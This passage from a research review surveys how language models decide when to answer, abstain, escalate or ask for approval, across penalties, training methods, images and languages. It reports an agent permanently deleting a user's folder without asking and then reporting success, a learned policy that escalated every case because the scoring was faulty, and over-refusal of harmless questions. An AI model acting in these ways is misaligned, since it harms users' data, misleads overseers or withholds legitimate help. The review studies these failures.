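|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 19 | −1.0 | 95% | 97.5% |

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The simplest way to make a model follow this rule is to state the penalty for a mistake in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests tell models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A 95% threshold therefore means *c* = 19.

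Most models respond poorly to such instructions. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*) told models the points for each outcome on multiple-choice questions. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6–42% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble at the same odds, the models refused 93–99% of the time. The models could apply the rule, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

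Splitting the work into three separate prompts, one for each of these skills, helped when the penalty for errors was large. When a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.5 to −1.3, still well below the zero that a model would get by refusing everything. When the penalty was small, the same method lowered scores because models refused too often. Refusing can be a mistake even when the penalty is large. In one example, a model that was 95% confident refused to answer on the grounds that the possible loss of 8 outweighed the gain of 1, although the expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

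Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that abstention hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, but GPT-5-mini's decisions were consistent with its stated confidence in only about a quarter of cases. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide for it whether to answer, all ten models lost fewer points. Each would still have done better by abstaining on every question, because the models were overconfident.

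A high abstention rate can also hide a failure to respond to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The models did poorly on the questions, so abstaining almost every time was sometimes reasonable. But even in a separate test that stated the chance that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they gave it. Larger models may respond better. The same paper describes an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they all scored below a model that always abstains.

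### Why one penalty teaches one threshold

A model trained with a fixed penalty of 1 for errors learns, at best, to answer when it is more than 50% sure. Because the penalty never changes during training, the model gets no reward for adjusting to a different one. If the penalty for an error later rises to 19, the model may still act at 60% confidence, when it should act only above 95%. The fixed rewards for abstaining in the search experiments have the same limitation.

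Varying the penalty in training did not work at first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The trained model refused about equally often at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which also caused trouble in the search experiments. In a group with three abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores −1.7 whether the penalty is 1 or 19, so the model can't learn the difference. Most groups in training contained only one or two distinct rewards and had this problem. Without the division, the wrong answer scores −0.75 when the penalty is 1 and −14.25 when it is 19.

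Large penalties then dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually shrink all the rewards for a target *t* to 1 − *t* times their original size. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this smaller scale, so at a target of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The threshold stays the same because the gain and the loss shrink by the same factor.

With these changes, a single 4B model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. It kept responding at targets up to 95%, although training had used targets only up to 90%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to vary its threshold, even though this model's accuracy fell short of the highest targets.

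He and colleagues trained the model on maths and on multi-step questions about Wikipedia. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it abstained more than a model trained with ordinary RLVR and lost about half as many points. But the accuracy of its remaining answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR. The training made the model more cautious on obscure facts but no better at telling which ones it knew.

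The range of thresholds used in training also matters. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* used SFT to train a 7B model at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at values it had not seen. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. As in the experiment where models abstained only when the prompt told them they could, a small change in wording was enough to override the abstention training.

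### Supplying the missing probability

The rule is easier to apply when the prompt supplies *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, along with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. When the prompt didn't state costs, GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate once the stated accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Replacing one model with the other could therefore unintentionally change how often a company's system asks for help.

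The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The training tasks involved hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, and an error cost from 2 to 50 times as much as escalating. On a new task, predicting which of two films a person would prefer, the model always decided correctly whether to escalate.

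The procedure transferred perfectly, but the prompt had supplied the hardest part, the model's accuracy figure. When the researchers removed that figure, the model used a made-up one, usually between 75% and 85%. It still made the right decision about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan tasks, because the exact figure hardly matters at extreme costs. When an error cost four times as much as escalation, the accuracy threshold for escalating was 75%, and only 48–68% of the model's decisions were right.

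*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives estimated probabilities to agents that must decide whether to gather more information. In its simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize, and checking a box reduces the prize's value. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when it was told the probabilities and allowed to reason, compared with 23% without the probabilities. That comparison is partly unfair, since nobody can find the best strategy without them. But with reasoning turned off, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of cases, even when it had the probabilities.

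In a more realistic test, the agent had to guess a data file's format from its name. It could check the format first or run its code at once. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always checked first, however small the penalty for running the code. When Ding and colleagues gave it estimates from a separate predictor, it varied its strategy with the penalties, though its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) applies the same idea to ambiguous requests, training a model to guess, cover several meanings or ask a question depending on the stated penalties.

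### Trying every action from the same saved state

A record of an agent's work shows what happened after the action it took, but not what would have happened if it had asked first. To find out, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools and talk to a user. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each kind of action the agent was allowed to take there: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it finish the task as usual. This gave them 3,115 outcomes to compare.

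They scored each outcome as

*U* = success − *λ* × interaction cost − *η* × critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. Both weights, *λ* and *η*, were 1 by default. Suppose asking leads to success at an interaction cost of 0.3, while acting at once also completes the task, at a cost of 0.1, but without authorization. Asking scores 0.7 and acting scores 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1.

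The researchers used these outcomes to train *SURE-Act*, a small model that predicts success, cost and critical errors for each kind of action the agent could take next, then picks the one with the highest predicted score. The agent itself doesn't change. Part of SURE-Act's training compares pairs of actions from the same saved state. If searching turned out 0.3 better than asking and SURE-Act predicted a difference of only 0.1, the 0.2 gap counts as error. Adding these comparisons improved its choices by an average of 0.031 within the original pool of tasks.

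SURE-Act's control also ends once it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, and the agent then finishes the task alone. The table shows changes in ToolSandbox's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 after a critical error. The intervals allow for variation between task families (groups of similar tasks).

| Tasks and agent | Gain in score | 95% interval | Change without the stopping rule | Change in critical-error rate |
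|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen families, Qwen3-4B | +0.0575 | −0.006 to +0.130 | −0.162 | +0.012 |
| Unseen families, Qwen3-8B | +0.0216 | −0.021 to +0.066 | −0.191 | +0.004 |
| Unseen families, Qwen3-14B | +0.0252 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Original pool, Qwen3-8B | +0.0344 | −0.019 to +0.080 | −0.071 | +0.022 |

The average gains on the 89 unseen families are encouraging, but the intervals for the two smaller agents include zero, so a new set of tasks might show no gain. Limiting interventions was essential. In the original pool, SURE-Act without the stopping rule intervened at 93% of decision points, compared with 23% with the rule, and made the agent worse. In a separate run on the unseen families, handing back control after five repeated proposals instead of three turned a gain of 0.023 into a loss of 0.007.

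The stopping rule may account for much of the gain. A simple schedule that intervened about as often but always chose the same kind of action did slightly worse than SURE-Act, but the difference could be due to chance. On saved states from the unseen families, SURE-Act picked the best action no more often than random choice would. It picked the worst action much less often than random choice would, but always searching did so even less often.

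SURE-Act also provides little evidence about asking for help. It chose to ask at only 0.36% of the saved decision points. In 24 pairs of tasks, Liu, Jiao and colleagues varied whether the agent could look up a missing fact in the environment or only the user knew it. SURE-Act preferred looking it up in both versions of every pair.

The experiment also does not show that agents take more care when the stakes rise, because each version of SURE-Act had a single fixed weight on critical errors. If an action either succeeds or causes a critical error, the default weight of 1 corresponds to *c* = 1, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%, ignoring interaction penalties. Critical errors became more frequent in all three comparisons that reported them, and the researchers state that the gains are in task completion, not safety.

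In a second environment, SURE-Act could hand customers over to a person, and it did so at all 6,771 decision points because of a fault in the scoring. The researchers had cut each trial short after a fixed number of turns, and the evaluator gave unfinished conversations a zero. Only a handover ended the conversation properly, so nothing else could earn points. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion about the method from this result, but it shows that an agent can learn to escalate everything when the scoring is faulty.

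### Confident and wrong about the consequences

All these methods rely on an estimate of *p* and *c*, and in most of them the model makes that estimate. If an agent reports 99% confidence when its real chance of success is 60%, it will act at *c* = 19, because 99% is above the 95% threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the threshold, so an agent that is ten points overconfident in effect uses a threshold of 85% instead of 95%.

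Misjudging the consequences is just as damaging. If the agent in the folder example believes that deleted files go to a recycle bin when deletion is actually permanent, it will take *c* to be 1 instead of 19. It will then delete the files without asking, even if its estimate of 90% is accurate.

No rule that uses only these estimates can detect such an agent, because a justified 99% and an unjustified 99% lead to the same decision. Recalibration can correct the average error, for example by treating every reported 99% as 60% if such reports have been right 60% of the time. But it lowers justified and unjustified reports alike, and it needs results from similar tasks. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a target of 75%, the system scored lower than one that always abstained. Probes can sometimes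 detect doubts that a model doesn't express, but a model that has never learned that a deletion is permanent may not have any doubts about it.

A developer could set *c* so high that no estimate passes the threshold. The agent would then ask every time, regardless of its confidence.

### Fixed approval for certain actions

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task can limit what the agent can correct later. One safeguard is to list the tools that delete, pay or publish, and have the software hold each call to them until a person approves it. The developer then judges the consequences in advance from what each tool does, and the agent's confidence doesn't affect whether it must ask.

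Agents do not seem to provide this protection reliably on their own. Liu and colleagues describe an AgentAbstain task whose instruction began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted the files and reported success, without asking for confirmation or mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. This fits the earlier finding that agents abstained about as often before actions that change something as before actions that only read. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a milder safeguard, an explicit option to quit, with 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios. That option helps only if the agent recognizes the danger, whereas an approval rule would have stopped the deletion even if the agent did not.

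The price is a large number of needless questions. If an agent is right about 99% of its deletions, a person has to review 1,000 requests to prevent ten errors. Asking every time is better on average than letting the agent act only when

*k* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *c*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 19, the right side is 0.2, so each approval must cost less than a fifth of what the task is worth. At *c* = 49, the limit rises to half the task's value. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error, but someone who has just approved a hundred correct requests may not read the next one closely.

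A fixed list can also miss harmful actions that don't involve the listed tools. A rule about deletions and payments would not have stopped GPT-5.4 from analyzing the confidential file in the earlier AgentAbstain example. Such cases still depend on the agent's judgment, so approval rules can supplement trained help-seeking but not replace it.

Developers can base exceptions on facts that software can check, which reduces the interruptions without relying on the agent's confidence. For example, the agent could delete a file without approval if a recent backup exists, or make a payment if it is small and the recipient is on an approved list. In the folder example, the agent could archive the files immediately but would need approval to delete them permanently, whether it was 90% or 99% sure it had the right folder.

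## Abstention across images and languages

Unlike a rule requiring approval for deletions, trained abstention may work differently depending on whether the user types a request in English, types it in Swahili or sends a photograph of a handwritten note. Nearly all the experiments so far used English text.

### What makes a question about a picture unanswerable

Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a closed white tablet bottle with a blue cap. The question "What does the leaflet say?" is about an absent object, since the picture shows no leaflet. "How many tablets are left?" is about a hidden detail. "Why is the cap red?" has a false premise, because the cap is blue. To detect it, the model has to check the question's wording against the picture, but it needs no medical knowledge, unlike with the false premise that prednisone is an antibiotic.

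Test-makers often create unanswerable questions by editing or removing part of the image, as *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) notes, and the editing can reveal that the question is unanswerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained probes on either the text or the image alone. On one existing test, a probe given only the question and its answer options predicted answerability with 90% accuracy. On part of another, where the makers had blanked out table cells, an image-only probe exceeded 99%. A model could do well on that part by abstaining whenever a table has an empty cell.

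He and Chen built their own test, VAD-R, with 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and removed questions whose wording revealed the label. They compared ordinary answering with prompting the model to say whether the question was answerable.

| Models | Abstention recall: answering → judging | False-abstention rate: answering → judging |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11% → 78% | 0% → 23% |
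| Three closed models | 16% → 95% | 2% → 32% |

When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, the models recognized most of the unanswerable ones but also rejected many answerable ones, so part of the rise in recall comes from rejecting more questions overall. But the gap between the rejection rates for unanswerable and answerable questions also grew from about 11 points to 55 in the open models, so the models had information about answerability that they rarely used when answering. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a direction computed from the judging prompt also separated answerable from unanswerable questions during ordinary answering, with an AUROC of 0.90.

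Hidden details are particularly difficult for models. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, and none exceeded 55% on both precision and recall when an object was hidden from view.

### Changing the instruction, the training and the activations

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) used the same 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images from the MoHoBench test throughout and changed everything else. A language model classified the responses. The table shows how often three models refused. The last five rows show results for prompts without an added instruction.

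| Condition | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction | 14% | 27% | 35% |
| Told to refuse if evidence is lacking, before the question | 41% | 65% | 65% |
| – same instruction after the question | 33% | 57% | 80% |
| Told to refuse what "should not be answered", before the question | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Told to refuse harmful requests, before the question | 27% | 33% | 33% |
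| After SFT | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| After preference training: DPO | 40% | 31% | 89% |
| – ORPO | 84% | 87% | 94% |
| – SimPO | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Steered toward refusal | 22% | 31% | 40% |

As with text, refusal depended heavily on the instruction. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals in the two InternVL models by about 8 points and raised them in Qwen by 15.

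The instruction about harmful requests nearly doubled InternVL3-2B's refusals, even though all the questions were harmless and the instruction told the models to answer harmless questions normally. Hardly any of these refusals mentioned safety, and the share that cited missing evidence rose from 9% to 16%. Merely mentioning refusal may have been enough to make this small model refuse more often. The other two models changed much less.

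Refusal rates also varied by type of question. Without an instruction, the models refused 28–71% of questions with false premises but only 1–6% of subjective or philosophical questions, which make up a third of the test. Giving an opinion about a picture is often harmless, so a low overall refusal rate exaggerates how often the models invent what they can't see.

SFT and ORPO raised refusals most, but many responses both refused and answered, as in "There is no leaflet in the picture, but it probably says to give the tablets with food." After ORPO, 33% of InternVL3-2B's responses were mixed like this. If the judge counted all of them among the 84% it labeled refusals, 51% of responses refused without answering. Refusals still increased with mixed responses excluded, so training did more than add disclaimers to answers.

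To check for over-abstention, Suresh and colleagues asked the trained models to explain what was in each image, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, changed by about two points at most. These checks rule out blanket refusal, but a request for a general description is easy to recognize as answerable. They don't show whether a trained model would still answer a specific question such as "What color is the cap?"

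For the steering experiment, the researchers computed a direction for each model by comparing its activations on unanswerable questions it had refused with its activations on unanswerable questions it had answered. They computed the direction without any instruction in the prompt, then added it unchanged under all seven combinations of instruction and position. Refusals rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1 to 15 points, while random directions had no reliable effect in the two conditions where the researchers tried them. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image.

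This is transfer across instructions within one test, which used the same kinds of question throughout. The direction was derived only from unanswerable questions, so it represents whatever differs between refusing such a question and answering it. That difference could be better recognition of the missing evidence or only a greater readiness to decline.

### From text to images

Few studies seem to train abstention on text and test it on images, or the reverse. The closest comparison is *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which tested 16 existing models on 1,404 pairs of physics videos. In each pair, one change makes the outcome impossible to determine from the video. The models detected impossibility in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. Probes could still separate the two kinds of video with an AUROC of up to 0.91, so much of the information needed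 to tell them apart was present in the models' activations.

Training on text might therefore improve abstention on text but leave abstention on images largely unchanged, if the visual signal has a weaker influence on the response. But these models weren't specifically trained to abstain, so the comparison can't show whether this happens.

Suresh and colleagues also cite MARS, a study of whether directions for safety refusal found in text work on images. A positive result would not show that abstention transfers, because safety refusal and abstention overlap only partly.

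There is some evidence of transfer from one set of images to another. He and Chen trained models to write a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before anything else. Part of the training loss is

max(0, *γ* − *s*(*v*_A − *v*_U)),

where *v*_A and *v*_U are the model's scores for the two tokens, *s* is +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones, and *γ* is the margin by which the correct token should win. Another part penalizes explanations and answers that fit the wrong token as well as the right one, which should discourage mixed responses.

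On new VAD-R questions, a 3B model's share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 57% to 86%. On TUBench, the test with the blanked-out cells, the trained model had an average F1 of 53%, about one point above GPT-4o. The paper's abstract compares its TUBench score only with those of other companies' models, so the comparison does not show how much of the score came from the training, and the blank cells may also have helped.

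### Knowing less and knowing one's limits less well

A model may abstain badly in a language because it can answer fewer questions correctly in that language, or because its confidence is a poorer guide to which of its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 400 in Hausa, and a developer wants no more than 20% of its answers to be wrong in either language. The model can answer every question in English. In Hausa, even if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could give only its 400 correct answers and at most 100 wrong ones. It would have to decline the other 500 because of its lower accuracy. If it has to decline more than 500 to meet the target, the additional abstentions are due to its confidence being an imperfect guide.

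*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared models' accuracy and confidence in English and 16 African languages, using 500 professionally translated questions per language. Averaged over seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy in the African languages was about half that in English. If confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered 51% of the African-language questions at their English error rate and abstained on the rest. With their actual confidence, measured by the probability of the chosen option, they could have answered 7.6%. The AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

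Recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it left the share of answerable questions unchanged because it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. That ranking was poor here, unlike in the earlier experiments with probes.

The two causes are hard to separate completely. Confidence also ranks answers badly on difficult English questions, and when Grimbly compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or harder questions. Translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of it.

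From the 1.5B to the 32B version of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, so the gap was wider in the larger model.

### Using feedback in several languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested methods developed in English on eight high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and seven low-resource ones: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. One method asks the model to state its confidence. With Aya-13B, a model built for many languages, this method's abstain accuracy fell from 61% in the high-resource languages to 49% in the low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so its stated confidence did little to separate the questions it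 could answer from those it couldn't.

Their alternative has the model propose an answer, write three comments on it in other languages, and use the comments to decide whether the answer is true. The model abstains if it decides the answer is not true. The table gives abstain accuracy on a translated version of MMLU for high-resource languages, then low-resource ones.

| Language of the comments | Aya-13B | GPT-4 |
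|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 51% / 55% | 73% / 61% |
| English | 61% / 60% | 79% / 62% |
| Chosen at random | 54% / 58% | 70% / 63% |
| Related to the question's language | 63% / 64% | 79% / 68% |

Related languages worked best for the low-resource group, but GPT-4 still had a gap of about 11 points. *CausalAbstain* (2025) later added a step to filter out unhelpful comments and reported further gains in some of the eight languages tested.

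Neither method trains the model's weights, so these results don't show that trained abstention carries over. Abstain accuracy also doesn't separate the two causes. A model that knows 35% of the answers in some language would score 65% by refusing every question, slightly more than Aya scored with related languages.

### When a translated label is wrong

Methods such as R-Tuning label a question "known" or "unknown" by checking whether the model answers it correctly. A developer might train the same behavior in another language by translating the questions and keeping their labels. This works for problems that lack a necessary fact, such as the payphone problem, which has no opening rate in any language. But the labels can be wrong for factual questions, because what a model can recall depends on the language of the question.

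Suppose a model gives the United States' fertility rate correctly in English but wrongly in Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria and its neighbors.

| Where the label comes from | Label | Effect when translated |
|---|---|---|
| English, where the model is right | Give the answer | In Yorùbá, the model learns to answer a question it gets wrong |
| Yorùbá, where the model is wrong | "I don't know" | In English, the model learns to withhold an answer it knows |

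The first error encourages guessing, and the second encourages over-abstention. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating how common these errors would be. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same 100 questions about official statistics in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. On the questions about the United States, average accuracy was 50% in English and 27% in Yorùbá. At least 24 of every 100 labels would therefore be wrong after translation from English to Yorùbá, and more would be wrong if the models answered some questions correctly only in Yorùbá.

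On the questions about Nigeria, accuracy was 20% in English and 11% in Yorùbá, so the minimum falls to nine. Fewer labels would be wrong because the models could not answer most of these questions correctly in either language. Accuracy in English differed by 30 points between countries, compared with nine points between English and Yorùbá for Nigeria, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than the language of the question. However, they counted refusals as wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the models refused questions they could not answer correctly.

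An "I don't know" label based on a model's English answers can also be wrong in another language. GPT-5.6 answered 31 of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo and 28 in English, so it got at least three right only in Igbo, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

The safest procedure is to translate the questions and relabel them using the model's answers in the new language. Even then, "I don't know" may not be the most useful response if the model could get the answer by using English. Asking for answers in English raised accuracy on the Yorùbá questions about Nigerian facts by only two points, but the questions were still in Yorùbá, and the models may have misread them. In Grimbly's experiment, translating the questions raised accuracy by nine points.

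Models can also misjudge their ability in a whole language. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick denied that it could write or speak Welsh, then translated a Welsh sentence correctly. If it acted on that denial, it would abstain from Welsh tasks it can do.

### Whether a model's sense of its limits carries over

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, looked inside the models for a signal shared across languages. They trained probes to separate questions with false premises from sound ones in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer, where guessing would give 50%.

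Much of the loss across languages came from a constant offset. The researchers reduced it by adding the difference between the two languages' average activations, *Δ*, to each question's activations, *h*. With a linear probe, the new score is

*θ* · (*h* + *Δ*) = *θ* · *h* + *θ* · *Δ*,

so every question in that language moves by the same amount, which is equivalent to setting a new threshold. Fitting a full linear map between the two languages nearly closed the rest of the gap.

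The responses were much worse than the probes. The table shows how often the models handled false-premise questions correctly, first without a hint that the premise might be false and then with one.

| Model | English | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 42% | 8% → 12% | 1% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59% → 72% | 33% → 45% | 31% → 38% |

In Khmer and Lao, the hint hardly helped the smaller model, so reluctance to challenge the user can't be the whole explanation there. The model may also have lacked the facts or language skills needed to correct the premise.

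Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to translate questions, without labeling which ones were answerable. Training on translations from Khmer to English raised the probes' average accuracy across languages by 2.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, to 88%. The improvement extended to languages outside that pair, but probe accuracy does not measure what the model tells a user.

Ordinary training can instead raise a model's confidence across languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mostly in high-resource languages. The models became more confident but no more accurate on questions in Yorùbá, which the training data did not include. Label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, prevented much of this. But as the African-language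 results show, matching confidence to accuracy more closely on average does not necessarily help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of training in one language and testing in others, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, asked each copy a TriviaQA question in English, and asked in a separate prompt whether it knew the answer. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one if its self-report matched whether the answer was correct. They then updated the model toward the copies that scored best.

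For Qwen2.5-3B, the paper's English results imply that the original model said it knew the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. The trained model said it knew the answer more often in both groups, but it was also much better at separating them.

Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other languages without further training. A model could plausibly learn in English to use a signal it also has in other languages. This training would not supply facts the model lacks, and it could help only as far as the signal in each language is reliable.
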